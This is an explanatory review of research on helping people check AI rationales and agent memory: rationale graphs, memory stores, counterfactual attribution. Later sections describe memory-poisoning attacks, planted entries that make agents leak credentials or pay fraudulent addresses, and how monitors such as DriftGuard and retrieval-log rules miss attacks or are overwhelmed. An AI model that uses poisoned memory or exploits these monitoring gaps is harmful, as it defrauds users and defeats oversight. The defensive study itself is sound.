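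On visual puzzles, the graph made people perform worse at both levels of difficulty. They rejected more of the correct rationales and, when the rationale was wrong, found the right answer less often.

Participants gave higher ratings to the less effective display for both kinds of puzzle, so user ratings would have been a poor basis for choosing between the displays. On verbal puzzles, people with the graph were 0.76 points less satisfied on a seven-point scale than people with the text, and rated the graph 0.72 lower for usability. On visual puzzles, people with the graph were 0.74 points more satisfied and found it more engaging and more helpful.

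Some comments suggest why the graph was less popular despite being more effective. A participant with verbal puzzles said of the AI, "Once it gets one thing wrong it's hard to follow the logic", and stopped trusting it to answer correctly. The graph exposed errors, which people disliked seeing, and they also complained that it had too many branches. People with the visual puzzles praised the graph for breaking a complicated pattern into simple parts. They also spent less time per question with it (28.2 seconds against 36.7), although they rated it as more demanding than text.

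### Why the picture puzzles came out differently

Wang and colleagues explain the reversal as a mismatch between the graph and the task. In a verbal puzzle, both the problem and the graph consist of statements, and the reader can check a box by looking at the boxes that lead into it. In a visual puzzle, a box might contain "color progression: 31 → 59 → 87", where the numbers are shades of grey. The reader has to find the right shapes in the grid, judge their shades by eye, remember the result and return to the graph. The arrows don't help with any of this. Participants asked for colours and highlights on the puzzle itself, and 27 per cent of those who had visual puzzles with text asked for similar overlays, so text didn't meet the need either.

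This account fits Larkin and Simon's view that a diagram helps only if it groups the facts a task needs. But it was formed after the results were known, and Wang and colleagues had expected the graph to be less useful for visual puzzles, not harmful.

They add that the graph gave people a false sense of understanding, which made flawed arguments look credible. Their figures support this less well. If flawed arguments had convinced people, over-trust should have risen most clearly, but it was the only measure that didn't change significantly. About three-quarters of the fall in appropriate trust came from people rejecting correct arguments. It seems more likely that readers couldn't verify the boxes and relied on their own answers instead. The shorter times are consistent with either explanation.

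The types of error may also have contributed. Of 60 maps for wrong answers that the researchers examined, 26 contained false or invented evidence and 30 drew a bad conclusion from valid evidence. False evidence was especially common in the visual puzzles and bad conclusions in the verbal ones. Arrows represent the move from evidence to conclusion, so a graph might help a reader catch a bad inference but not a false premise. The experiment can't separate this explanation from the mismatch account, because the type of error varied with the type of puzzle. The difference would matter in the supplier case, where the assistant's reasoning is entirely verbal but its fault might be a false statement about the register. The reader would have to check the register to find out.

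### Readers who like hard thinking

Before the experiment, participants answered four questions about their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy effortful thinking. One item was "I would prefer complex to simple problems." The graph reduced over-trust more among people who scored high. On verbal puzzles, the higher-scoring half followed wrong rationales 19.5 percentage points less often with the graph than with text, while the lower-scoring half showed no reliable difference.

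Across the whole sample, people who scored higher on need for cognition rejected more wrong arguments with the graph, but they also showed a larger increase in under-trust, rejecting more right arguments. Their need for cognition made no significant difference to the graph's effect on appropriate trust. People who became more suspicious of everything would produce the same pattern, though Wang and colleagues conclude that graphs help those who are willing to work through them. Wang and colleagues describe this analysis as exploratory, so it supports measuring both kinds of mistake in future studies but not yet selecting reviewers by personality.

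### An argument for an answer is not a record of the decision

All of these results concern whether people can check an argument. A graph doesn't show whether the argument reflects how the model reached its answer, a property called faithfulness.

Graphionale takes a question and an answer and asks the model to build an argument connecting them. For the wrong rationales, the researchers picked an incorrect answer at random and had the model argue for it. The model had not chosen those answers, so the graphs could not describe a decision it had made. The errors in Zhou and colleagues' maths solutions were also planted.

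Such arguments are still useful for judging an answer, because a wrong answer is hard to defend well. Graphionale's maps for wrong answers had missing evidence, false evidence and bad conclusions, faults that were almost entirely absent from its maps for right answers. In the supplier case, the manager could ask for one argument for paying 4417 and another for paying 9032. The argument for 4417 would probably need a false premise or an unsupported step, like the arrow from P3 to C, so comparing the two would help the manager choose the right account.

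It would not show the manager why the assistant paid the wrong one in September. Perhaps the note came first in the prompt, or the assistant had used 4417 so often that the register's entry made no difference. An argument written afterwards might include only the claim that the note was reliable. A company that acted on this explanation might add a rule for checking that notes are reliable, and the next payment could still go wrong for the original reason.

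ReasonDiag and Hippo draw reasoning that the model wrote before its answer. This is closer to the process, if the interface can get hold of the text. Chen and colleagues list what seven providers made available in March 2026:

| Reasoning available to developers | Providers and example models |
|---|---|
| Full text | Anthropic (Claude Opus 4), DeepSeek (R1), Qwen (3 and 3.5), Mistral (Magistral) |
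| Summary | OpenAI (GPT-5), Google (Gemini 3) |
| None | xAI (Grok 3 and 4) |

OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI all showed summaries of their models' reasoning to users of their own apps. ReasonDiag can graph a summary that has enough steps, though in less detail. But the graph then shows the provider's rewording of the reasoning, not the original. If the summary in the baseball example had left out the words "I'm not sure", the graph would not have shown the change from doubt to certainty.

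Even with the full text, the edges in these graphs represent relations between sentences. ReasonDiag's edges record which steps another model judged to be premises, and its logical check tests whether a conclusion follows from them. Hippo also relies on another model's judgement of meaning to highlight the parts of the tree that match each sentence of the response. A rationale could pass all these checks and still be unfaithful to how the model reached its answer.

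Testing for that requires an intervention, such as changing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. Hippo already lets a user delete a node and have the model answer again. Pang and colleagues used this to make responses more personal, but a reviewer could use it to test a supposedly decisive step. If the answer stays the same after the step is deleted, the step may not have been decisive. The result is only suggestive, because the model may work out the missing step again.

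Another approach is to rerun the September payment without the saved note. This can test a rationale as well as a provenance link. If the assistant then pays 9032, and its original rationale never mentioned the note, the rationale left out something that determined the outcome, however sensible its graph looked. The test needs several reruns, because models don't always give the same answer twice. A third option is to compare the written reasoning with the model's internal computation, though this has its own difficulties.

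A model's stated reasoning can be worth monitoring even if it isn't fully faithful. Chen and colleagues give early detection of misbehaviour as one reason to read it, and this only requires the text to contain a warning sign when something is wrong. If the assistant writes "the register disagrees, but I'll use the note", the manager can stop the payment without knowing everything else that influenced it. The manager can conclude much less when no such sentence appears, because the assistant may have ignored the register without saying so. None of the four studies tested whether people notice such signs. Their participants looked for wrong sums, false facts and bad inferences, or gave their opinions on ethical dilemmas. A graph that helps readers find bad inferences may not help them notice that a model is working towards something it wasn't asked to do.

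An interface can at least label its graph with the source. An argument written to defend a given answer, a provider's summary and the model's full reasoning can all produce the same tidy diagram, and a reviewer should treat them differently. The label would take little effort to add, but it is uncertain whether reviewers would take it into account, just as it was for the inferred links in ExecWeave.

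## Inspecting and correcting what an agent remembers

A rationale for the September payment might omit the note that gave 4417, but the manager could still have found and corrected that note in the assistant's memory. How much work this takes depends on how the assistant stores its memories and whether the interface also shows when the assistant uses them.

### Files, lists, vectors and graphs

The simplest store is a text file that the agent reads before it works. Many coding agents use a Markdown file (plain text with light formatting) that both the developer and the agent can edit. Each time the user sends a message, the software commonly copies the whole file into the model's input before the agent starts work. Other assistants keep a list of separate entries in a database and revise it on their own after each response, and the user may see only a summary.

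A vector store suits collections that are too large to copy into every prompt. The software converts each entry into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and retrieves the entries that best match the task. Xu (2025), in *Memory Management and Contextual Consistency for Long-Running Low-Code Agents*, measures the match by cosine similarity:

$$\text{similarity} = \frac{\mathbf{v}_{\text{entry}} \cdot \mathbf{v}_{\text{task}}}{\|\mathbf{v}_{\text{entry}}\| \, \|\mathbf{v}_{\text{task}}\|}$$

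The result is close to 1 when the vectors point in nearly the same direction. The score depends on what an entry is about, not on whether it is still true, so notes giving 4417 and 9032 would probably score almost equally for the task of paying the merchant. *SodaMem* (2026) gives the example of a user who says "I love spicy food", later mentions cutting down on spice, and then asks what to cook. A simple search may return the first statement.

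A knowledge graph stores each fact as an edge between two entities. In "Kendra loves Adidas shoes", an example from Zep's *Context Graph overview*, Kendra and the shoes are nodes and "loves" is the edge. Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues (2025) introduced Zep, a commercial memory service, in a paper of the same name. Zep's graph also links facts to their source material. *Mem0* (Chhikara, Khant and colleagues, 2025) describes another memory system with a graph variant, which represents relations among the things people mention in conversation. The survey *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) argues that logs and summaries leave contradictions, supporting evidence and periods of validity implicit, while a graph can represent them directly.

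Some memory stores have no readable entries. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that keeps its memory in a matrix of numbers, which changes with each update. A reviewer can view a sentence or a graph edge next to its source, but to correct a fact in the matrix, they would first need evidence of which updates produced that fact.

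### One account number with two sets of dates

Suppose the company had connected the supplier register to the assistant's memory. The merchant changes banks on 1 June, and the change reaches the memory on 10 June. The software could overwrite 4417 with 9032, or it could keep both numbers with their dates.

Zep does the latter with a framework called Graphiti. As *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* (2026) explains, Graphiti stores when each fact became true and when it stopped being true, so it can answer where a user lived in February even if the user has since moved. *A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) separates valid time, when a fact is true in the world, from transaction time, when the database records it. Each memory has one permanent node, and each update adds a new version with four timestamps. For the merchant's account, they might look like this:

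| | 4417 | 9032 |
|---|---|---|
| True from | 1 February | 1 June |
| True until | 1 June | still true |
| Entered in memory | 3 February | 10 June |
| Marked as ended in memory | 10 June | not ended |

If the software had kept only 9032, the manager would see an April payment to an account that doesn't match the memory and might report it as an error. The first two rows show that 4417 was correct in April.

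The other two rows help explain errors. If the assistant had paid account 4417 on 5 June, the payment would have been wrong, because 9032 was already the merchant's account. But the memory didn't contain 9032 until five days later, so the assistant could not have retrieved it from there. To prevent this error, the company would need a faster connection to the register, not a stricter instruction to follow stored notes.

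A new value can also conflict with an old one for different reasons. The merchant may have changed banks, the register and an email may disagree, or a clerk may have typed the wrong digits. *MoM* (2026) uses a graph that never deletes anything and has a separate type of edge for each case. A *supersedes* edge links a version to the one it replaces, an *alternative-of* edge links competing versions, and a *revokes* edge marks a version as withdrawn. A rule that always kept the newest entry would treat all three cases alike, so a mistaken or fraudulent email could replace a correct number.

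Keeping versions would not have prevented the original September error, because the clerk's edit never reached the assistant's memory. A temporal graph would have shown 4417 with no end date, like any current fact. The software also has to extract facts correctly. *Beyond Memory Leaderboards* attributes many of the remaining errors in one family of graph memories to extraction, not to searching the graph. If a model stored "Smith Timber" and "Smith & Sons Timber" as two merchants, it could attach 9032 to one and leave 4417 in force for the other.

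A text file could record the same history as a graph, with the lines "4417 until 1 June" and "9032 from 1 June", and a manager could read it just as easily. *SodaMem* describes Markdown diaries as a strong and cheap baseline, but weak at tracking order, sources and what is current. Any store that keeps old values also keeps old bank details, and Lin and colleagues point out that restoring an earlier state can conflict with a later request to erase data.

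### What a reviewer needs to know about a stored note

Finding an entry is only the beginning, because the agent may not have used it. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *MemoSync*, interviewed 12 developers who regularly use coding agents on several projects. From these interviews they identified four aspects of memory that developers want to see and control: how the store changes, which entries the agent selects for a turn, how it applies them, and what effect they have on the result. For the September payment, these become four questions:

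| Question | In the September run |
|---|---|
| What is stored, and in what scope? | 4417, for all payments to this merchant |
| What did the agent select for this turn? | The note, which went into the prompt |
| What did the agent apply? | Apparently the note, since the payment call contained 4417 |
| What effect did it have? | Money went to the wrong account, if the note caused the choice |

If an interface answers only the first question, the manager has to guess the rest. Nine of the 12 developers said they could see the memory store but not which entries the agent had picked for a turn. Seven had tried asking the agent to repeat what it remembered, which produces another self-report. Eleven couldn't tell whether a particular entry had been used, ignored or misapplied.

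None of the developers maintained the memory continuously, and ten typically checked it only after a result went wrong. One opened his agent's memory during the interview and found more than a thousand lines, many of them details of past runs. A manager with many suppliers would probably also open the merchant's note only after the money had gone missing.

### A turn with MemoSync

Zhang and colleagues built MemoSync to bring these checks into ordinary work. They illustrate it with Ben, an invented developer who is adding the payment service Stripe to an online shop. Before the agent starts, MemoSync lists proposed changes to the agent's memory and saves only those Ben approves. He saves a project-wide rule that all amounts are in US dollars, while a development server's port number applies only to the current session.

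MemoSync also suggests a lesson from another of Ben's projects, about recomputing order totals before requesting a Stripe payment. It first removes the details of the old project, leaving a general rule never to trust a total that the customer's browser submits. It then rewrites the rule for the new shop and shows Ben all three versions. He accepts the version for the new shop, but only for the current session. The final part of the review checks for outdated, duplicate and conflicting entries. One stored rule requires prices in whole cents and another in decimal dollars, so Ben keeps the first and archives the second.

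Next, MemoSync lists the entries proposed for the agent's prompt, with a prediction of how the agent will use each one. Ben can remove entries, add others or ask for changes in plain language. He settles on six and starts the run.

The agent cites an entry whenever it acts on one, and Ben can hover over the citation to read the full entry. He sees the agent write "Reading the order total from the request body" and cite the rule against trusting submitted totals, which this step breaks. Ben stops the run, types a correction and lets the agent continue from there.

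Because an agent can also break a rule without citing it, the system audits every turn in a separate copy of the conversation. The audit checks the turn against each selected entry and gives one of four verdicts: the agent violated the entry, the entry shaped what the agent did, nothing in the turn required it, or it had no visible effect. Labels show which verdicts come from the audit and which rely on the agent's own citations. In Ben's second turn, the audit finds that the agent recorded $12.50 as 12.5 instead of 1250 cents. Ben opens the evidence and makes the whole-cents rule mandatory for the next turn.

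The audit has two limits that matter in the supplier case. It runs on the same underlying software as the working agent, so it may repeat that agent's misunderstandings. It also tests whether the agent followed its memory, not whether the memory was right. For the September payment, it would probably report that the note giving 4417 *shaped* the result, so a manager scanning for violations would find none.

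The earlier check for outdated entries is more likely to catch the error. MemoSync's checking processes can open files and run commands, so a version for supplier payments could compare the note with the register before the assistant sends any money. Its designers would have to build in that comparison, because the conversation with the assistant might contain nothing about the change.

### Testing MemoSync against two ordinary kinds of memory

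Zhang and colleagues tested MemoSync with 132 people who had used AI coding assistants, 44 in each of three groups. The first group had automatic memory, which the agent updated without asking. They could read a summary and request changes in conversation, but couldn't edit entries directly. The second group shared a Markdown file with the agent, and the third used MemoSync. Everyone worked with the same coding agent on an apartment-rental site and a car-rental site, in two sessions each.

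After each session, participants saw every entry in the agent's memory and rated it from 1 to 5. Memory alignment on content measures how closely the stored text matched what the participant wanted stored. Monitoring accuracy on content measures how well the participant judged what the agent remembered. Both convert the rating *q* to a score between 0 and 1:

$$\text{score} = \frac{q - 1}{4}$$

A rating of 4 therefore gives 0.75, or 75 per cent.

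| | MemoSync | Automatic | Shared file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory alignment, content | 88.0% | 77.6% | 66.2% |
| Monitoring accuracy, content | 93.6% | 87.1% | 76.2% |
| Task score | 59.8% | 47.7% | 51.1% |
| Monitoring actions per person | 70.3 | 7.3 | 8.7 |
| Control actions per person | 25.3 | under 1 | under 1 |

MemoSync's leads over both alternatives on the first three measures are statistically significant. The most tangible measure, the task score, is based on a 30-point list of things the finished sites should do, such as filtering apartments or rejecting impossible dates. MemoSync users averaged about 17.9 points, against 15.3 with the shared file and 14.3 with automatic memory. In earlier trial runs, the agent alone, without stored memory, earned about half the points. Users with automatic memory therefore scored slightly lower than the agent alone, although Zhang and colleagues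 did not test that difference statistically.

The cause of the higher task score is less clear. MemoSync users were already ahead in the first session, when they had no earlier session to draw on. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the system captured useful requirements from the first turn. But reviewing proposed entries may also have prompted people to think harder about what they wanted, and a simple checklist might do the same. Extra computation probably doesn't explain the difference, because MemoSync used the fewest tokens of the three systems, even counting its extra model calls.

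The two baselines also show that a memory people understand better isn't necessarily more useful to the agent. People with the shared file knew less about what the agent remembered than people with automatic memory, yet they built significantly better sites. Zhang and colleagues think the file preserved technical details the agent could reuse, while automatic memory compressed or discarded them. MemoSync shows people a short summary of each entry and lets the agent load the details when it needs them.

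The extra checking did not seem to make the work feel harder. The study found no significant differences in reported workload, usability or working time, and further tests suggested that any difference in workload was smaller than half a standard deviation. However, the action counts partly reflect the design, because MemoSync shows people proposals and counts each approval as a control action, so the counts don't show that people chose to inspect the memory about ten times as often.

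### What the memory scores can and cannot establish

The score for monitoring accuracy doesn't distinguish accuracy from trust. Every entry in the questionnaire was in the agent's memory, so the correct rating was always 5. An attention check caught people who weren't reading, but someone who read every entry and believed that the agent remembered everything perfectly would have scored 100 per cent. An interface that made people more trusting would therefore seem to make them more accurate. To separate the two, the questionnaire would need plausible entries that the agent had never stored.

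Memory alignment has a similar gap because it covers only stored entries, so a requirement the agent failed to save can't lower the score. MemoSync users had also approved many of their entries during the task, and people may rate text higher when they have already accepted it.

The questions about scope are a better test, because the correct answer could be session, project or personal. When scope counted, MemoSync's overall lead over automatic memory was not significant for either monitoring accuracy or memory alignment. MemoSync users identified the scope the agent had assigned in 76.2 per cent of cases, compared with 70.5 per cent for automatic memory (p = 0.116). The two groups also did not differ significantly in how often the stored scope matched what people wanted (p = 0.126), or in how often content and scope both matched (p = 0.101). MemoSync did significantly better than the shared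 file on all of these measures. It also did significantly better than both alternatives on control accuracy, which measures how fully the finished code implemented what people wanted remembered, whether or not scope counted. All three groups averaged about 90 per cent or more on control accuracy.

The choice of projects may partly explain this. Both were rental sites built with the same technology, so rules from the first seldom caused trouble in the second. Scope matters more when misapplying a rule would cause harm, for example if an assistant applied one merchant's payment terms to another. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested such cases.

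Participants also rated how far the agent had applied each entry, and a language model rated the same thing from the finished code. The two ratings differed by an average of 0.19 points on the five-point scale with MemoSync, 0.42 with automatic memory and 0.38 with the shared file. This comes closer to measuring oversight, because it compares people's beliefs with the agent's work. But the agents applied most entries in all three groups, and MemoSync's agent applied them most faithfully. Someone who always assumed that the agent had followed its memory would therefore have had a smaller gap with MemoSync, even without learning anything from the display.

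GPT-5.6 Sol, the language model that produced these ratings, also judged the task scores. To check it, two researchers independently labelled 200 memory entries, and the model agreed with their final labels 97.5 per cent of the time. This is good evidence for the ratings of memory use, but it may not apply to the task scores, which require different judgements, such as whether a booking page works.

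To examine why MemoSync users had better alignment on content and scope together, Zhang and colleagues also ran an exploratory mediation analysis, which estimates how much of a difference between groups passes through an intermediate measure. The estimated effect through monitoring accuracy was 20.2 percentage points relative to the shared file (95% interval 9.2 to 30.6) and 11.0 points relative to automatic memory (0.01 to 21.5). The effect through control accuracy was not significant in either comparison.

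The MemoSync paper concludes that the system improved alignment mainly by helping people know what the agent remembered. The analysis can't establish that, because the experiment assigned people to interfaces, not to levels of monitoring accuracy. The two scores also both depend on the stored scope. Alignment compares it with the scope a person *wanted*, and monitoring accuracy compares it with the scope the person *thought* the agent had assigned. Anyone who gives the same answer to both questions will match the stored scope on both or neither, so the scores will tend to be correlated whatever the interface does.

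### A week of ordinary use

Nine developers then used MemoSync on their own projects for a week. One left the agent working while he wrote a paper. When he returned, the audit had flagged an entry the agent hadn't followed. He said that with his previous tools he "would have just moved on and missed this deviation." Another stopped a run as soon as the agent cited the wrong entry.

For six of the nine, the agent worked for longer stretches later in the week, and some participants said they had become more willing to delegate. This could be well-founded trust, since they could return to the records and catch up, or it could be the start of over-trust. The deployment had no comparison group and did not measure how many errors people missed, so it can't show which.

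Participants also wanted fewer confirmations. Two asked the system to skip the selection step for simple instructions, and another wanted it to fix any error the audit found without waiting for approval. That would be convenient for a naming rule in code, but a company would probably want confirmation every time for bank details, and the software would need to tell these cases apart. Zhang and colleagues say that current models are poor at judging how serious a change to memory is.

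### Memory drawn as a tree or network

MemoSync uses a board rather than a node-link diagram. The board has a column for each scope, lists of entries, citations and audit verdicts. The experiment is therefore evidence for making memory visible and editable when it is used, but not for drawing it as a graph. It also suggests that access to the contents isn't enough, because people with the shared file could read everything in it but had the lowest monitoring accuracy.

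Several tools draw an agent's memory as a graph, but there appears to be no controlled study of whether these graphs help people inspect or correct the memory. One of the more elaborate designs, *MemLens* (Wei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), splits conversations into sentence-sized entries, groups them under summaries and displays the result as a clickable tree. The colour of each node shows how much the entry contributes to the quality of the agent's answers.

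This contribution is a Shapley value, a method of dividing credit among things that work together. Let $V(S)$ be the improvement in an answer when a small model receives the set of entries $S$, as scored by another model. With $n$ entries in total, the value of entry $i$ is:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \text{ without } i} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[V(S \text{ with } i) - V(S)\bigr]$$

The formula averages an entry's contribution across every order in which the entries could arrive. Suppose two notes contain the same payment terms, and either one alone improves the answer by 0.6. Whichever arrives first adds 0.6 and the other adds nothing, so each has a value of 0.3. If the software keeps only entries with a value of at least 0.4, it will delete both notes and lose the payment terms. MemLens also merges very similar entries, which should prevent many such cases, but a person who sees two pale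 nodes could easily delete both by hand.

The colours don't show whether an entry is still true. The note giving 4417 would have improved every answer about the merchant's account until June, and it would keep a high value afterwards if the scoring model had no information about the change. Wei and colleagues demonstrate the system on more than 2,000 conversations with a simulated student and report no study with human users.

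Xu proposes a timeline instead of a tree. Faded icons mark entries that the software is likely to forget, and users can pin an entry, strike it out or merge it into a summary. The score behind the icons is a weighted sum of recency, relevance to the current task and the user's own rating:

$$S = \alpha R + \beta E + \gamma U$$

This formula doesn't measure truth either, and a manager who pinned the merchant's note in February would have protected it long after June. Xu's test used simulated user feedback. His paper also includes a chart in which performance slowly rises with his system and falls when the agent keeps everything. The code printed with the chart builds in both trends, so the chart illustrates his expectation and is not evidence for it.

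Companies that sell memory software also provide viewers. Cognee's has four views of the same graph: the network, a summary by type, a map of how documents became entries, and a layout that places entries with similar meanings close together. In the last view, notes giving 4417 and 9032 would probably appear side by side, which could help a reviewer notice the conflict. That view can also highlight the entries that an earlier query retrieved. This would help the manager see what the assistant had selected in September, though not whether it had acted on the note.

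A separate Cognee view shows ownership from an organisation through its users and agents to their datasets and files, and can link entries to the files they came from. It needs careful access settings because, when several organisations share an installation, an unrestricted request returns all of their users, datasets and files, which could expose information to the wrong people. Researchers use similar tools. For example, the annotation software in *MemTrace* (2026), a project on tracing memory errors, includes an interface for exploring memory operations as a graph.

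If only one account number has changed, a table with dates would probably serve the manager as well as any of these drawings. A graph is more likely to help when the answer depends on several links, such as which of the assistant's notes come from the same February email.

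## Tracing a bad action back to a stored memory

The manager can know which notes came from the February email without knowing which entry led the assistant to pay the wrong account. MemoSync's audit would ask a model to judge which entry was responsible. Rerunning the decision without a suspected entry is a stronger test.

### What a record of retrieval can establish

The record of what the assistant retrieved is a sensible place to start, because an entry that never reached the prompt can't have influenced the decision directly. The record usually contains several candidates. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant that retrieves five entries before booking a flight. One is harmless but looks suspicious because it has unusual wording and closely matches the task. Another reads like a routine booking note but contains a fraudulent payment address. The assistant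 stops leaking the user's credentials only when the researchers neutralise the routine-looking entry.

*Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning* (Leong, 2026) tests how much a monitor can learn from the log of an agent's tool calls alone. The monitor's rule flags any session in which the agent retrieves something from memory and then sends a message. Whether the log contains the retrieval depends on how the agent reaches its memory. When the harmful instruction was available only through a logged tool, a retrieval preceded the harmful action in all 289 successful attacks. When the surrounding software placed memory entries in the prompt automatically, the log showed the agent retrieving the harmful entry in none of 141. Leong treats the second figure as provisional because it comes from too few distinct scenarios.

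The share of cases that retrieval records cover therefore varies between systems. If an assistant's software copies a memory file into every prompt, its tool log would contain no retrieval. Developers can record that step separately, and existing logging standards already have a category for it.

The rule failed as a standalone detector because agents also retrieve before sending in harmless work, such as looking up a colleague's address and then writing to them. In tests with 13 models, the rule flagged between 24.7 and 57.6 per cent of harmless sessions. If one session in a hundred were an attack, at most 3.85 per cent of its flags would be correct. A second rule, against unfamiliar recipients, flagged all 129 legitimate emails to outside businesses, and the two rules combined still flagged 45 per cent. An earlier version of the paper recommended the retrieval rule as a first filter, but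 Leong has withdrawn that advice.

A complete log can show that an agent retrieved an entry before it acted, but not that the entry caused the action. In one set of 40 successful attacks, the harmful instruction did not come from the agent's memory. In 12 of them, the agent still looked up stored facts before acting, and those facts were nearly always unrelated to the attack. A reviewer who relied on the order of events would have suspected the wrong entries.

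### Repeating the decision without an entry

Counterfactual attribution compares what the agent did with what it does when one entry is missing. The software restores the state just before the decision, including the task, the earlier steps and the tool results. It removes an entry and lets the agent decide again several times. The payment tool must be a simulation, or each repeat would send real money. The influence of entry *m* is then:

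$$\text{influence}(m) = \text{error rate with } m - \text{error rate without } m$$

Suppose the assistant had three entries in its prompt in September:

- **A:** "Pay the timber merchant at the account ending 4417."
- **B:** "If a saved note and the supplier register disagree, follow the note." A clerk gave this instruction in March, when the register was unreliable.
- **C:** "The timber merchant's invoices are due within 30 days."

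The register's answer, 9032, is also in the prompt every time. The manager runs the decision ten times with each combination of entries, with these invented results:

| Entries in the prompt | Payments to 4417, out of 10 |
|---|---|
| A, B and C | 9 |
| B and C (A removed) | 0 |
| A and C (B removed) | 1 |
| A and B (C removed) | 9 |
| A only | 1 |
| B only | 0 |
| C only | 0 |
| None | 0 |

Removing one entry at a time correctly rules out C as a cause. It gives A an influence of 0.9 and B an influence of 0.8, which add up to 1.7, although there is only 0.9 to explain. Neither entry has much effect alone, because the outdated number causes the error only when the assistant also has the rule that tells it to ignore the register. A manager who saw only the two scores might wrongly conclude that the assistant had two separate reasons to pay 4417.

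If the manager deletes only A, the error disappears, but B remains in the store and may cause the same mistake with the next supplier that changes banks. Deleting only B corrects this payment but leaves an outdated account number in memory. The Shapley value used in MemLens would assign a credit of 0.5 to A, 0.4 to B and nothing to C. Those shares add up correctly, but the manager would still need the full table to see that A and B work only in combination.

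Duplicates cause the opposite problem. If B were instead a second note giving 4417, the assistant could rely on either copy, so removing one would change nothing. Both notes would score about zero, and the manager might wrongly conclude that memory played no part in the error. The manager would have to remove both notes to see their influence.

Testing every combination of entries quickly becomes impractical. At ten runs per combination, three entries require 80 runs, and ten entries, which have 1,024 combinations, require more than 10,000. One compromise is to remove all entries from the same source together. Ten runs per combination are enough to distinguish nine errors from one, but not nine from six, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30 on Fisher's exact test).

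An interface could show these results by labeling the link from a note to a payment "9 of 10 with this entry, 0 of 10 without" instead of drawing a plain arrow. It could also bracket A and B together so that a reader doesn't mistake a joint cause for two independent ones.

### MemAudit: ranking entries after harm has occurred

*MemAudit* (Tan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) combines this test with a check for entries that don't fit the rest of the store. For each event in a set of harmful events, it removes the retrieved entries one at a time and repeats the decision. It then adds up each entry's influence across all the events.

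It then builds a graph with a node for every entry in the store. The edges represent similarity of meaning and logical consistency, which a language model assesses for pairs of entries. An entry's anomaly score is high if it contradicts entries on the same subject:

$$\text{anomaly}(m_i) = \sum_{j} \text{inconsistency}(m_i, m_j) \times \text{similarity}(m_i, m_j)$$

The sum covers the entry's neighbours in the graph. The program puts both scores on a common scale, weights influence at 0.6 and anomaly at 0.4, and removes the highest-ranked entries. It uses the graph only for this calculation, so the results don't show whether a drawing of the graph would help a reviewer.

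The researchers tested the method on memory stores with deliberately contaminated entries. One agent answered multiple-choice questions and another shopped on a simulated website. The table shows the percentage of affected tasks in which the contamination succeeded, before and after removal.

| Task and model | Before | Most-retrieved entries removed | Influence score only | Anomaly score only | Both scores |
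|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, GPT-4o | 70.0 | 67.0 | 32.0 | 46.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, GPT-4o-mini | 50.0 | 52.0 | 34.0 | 32.0 | 0.0 |
| Questions, DeepSeek | 70.0 | 73.0 | 28.0 | 49.0 | 10.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o | 83.3 | 69.2 | 48.3 | 47.2 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, GPT-4o-mini | 80.0 | 77.2 | 46.1 | 45.0 | 0.0 |
| Shopping, DeepSeek | 80.0 | 66.2 | 45.6 | 50.0 | 0.0 |

Removing the most frequently retrieved entries helped little, which is direct evidence that retrieval frequency is a poor guide to influence. Even on its own, each of MemAudit's scores did better, and combining them did much better still. The paper gives DeepSeek's result on the questions as 10 per cent in most places but as 0 in a later comparison.

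These figures probably overstate how well the method would work in a company. The harm score checked for the exact outcome the contamination was meant to produce, whereas a manager may not know how to define the error in advance. Tan and colleagues also retested the agents on the same tasks used for the diagnosis. The results also depended heavily on how influence was weighted. At 0.4 or 0.8 instead of 0.6, the contamination still succeeded in 19 to 40 per cent of tasks. A different memory store might need a different weight.

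The method stops working when contaminated entries become common. In the question task, it eliminated nearly all the harm when they made up 20 per cent of the store. At 25 per cent, the contamination still succeeded in 40 to 70 per cent of tasks, and at 50 per cent it succeeded in 90 to 100 per cent. The shopping agent showed a similar drop in protection between 15 and 24 per cent. Tan and colleagues explain that the bad entries begin to reinforce one another. Removing one leaves others with the same effect, as with the duplicate notes, and a large group of consistent entries no longer looks anomalous.

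The anomaly score could even flag the correct entry as the suspect. Suppose the store holds three old notes giving 4417, all copied from the February email, and one recent, correct note giving 9032. The 9032 note contradicts three neighbours, while each old note contradicts only one. If the notes are equally similar, the 9032 note's anomaly score will be three times as high. The influence score should counteract this, because removing the 9032 note wouldn't prevent the wrong payment. But the three duplicates may also have low influence scores, because removing any one of them leaves the other two.

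### DriftGuard: estimating influence before the agent acts

MemAudit needs a harmful event to work from, and repeating every decision while an agent is running would be slow. Pan and colleagues do the repeats in advance and use the results to train a model that predicts them. DriftGuard's training data consist of pairs of runs that start from the same saved state. In one, the agent has its original entries. In the other, a language model has rewritten one entry to take out any suspected harmful instruction while keeping the useful facts. The researchers repeat each pair three times and take a majority vote on whether the rewriting:

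- changed the agent's next action
- prevented an attack
- prevented a breach of policy
- allowed a failed task to succeed.

Before the agent acts, the trained model uses the task, the steps so far and the retrieved entries to estimate the probability of each of the four results. If any estimate reaches a threshold, another model rewrites the entry and the agent continues with the new version.

Pan and colleagues compared detectors by setting each to flag 10 per cent of harmless entries and measuring how many harmful ones it caught. The table gives their results for an agent using GPT-5.6 Luna. The last column is calculated from the other figures and the 10 per cent false-alarm rate.

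| Test set | Harmful share of entries | Caught by DriftGuard | Caught by Claude Opus 5, given examples | DriftGuard flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MINJA | 6.4% | 66.8% | 53.2% | 31% |
| AgentPoison | 10.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% | 46% |
| MPBench | 4.1% | 55.2% | 39.8% | 19% |

DriftGuard beat the best general-purpose model on every set, but it missed between a quarter and a half of the harmful entries. Most of its flags would also be false because harmful entries are so rare. Out of 1,000 entries from MPBench, it would flag about 23 harmful and 96 harmless ones. The comparison fixes the false-alarm rate at 10 per cent, but the rate in use would depend on the threshold.

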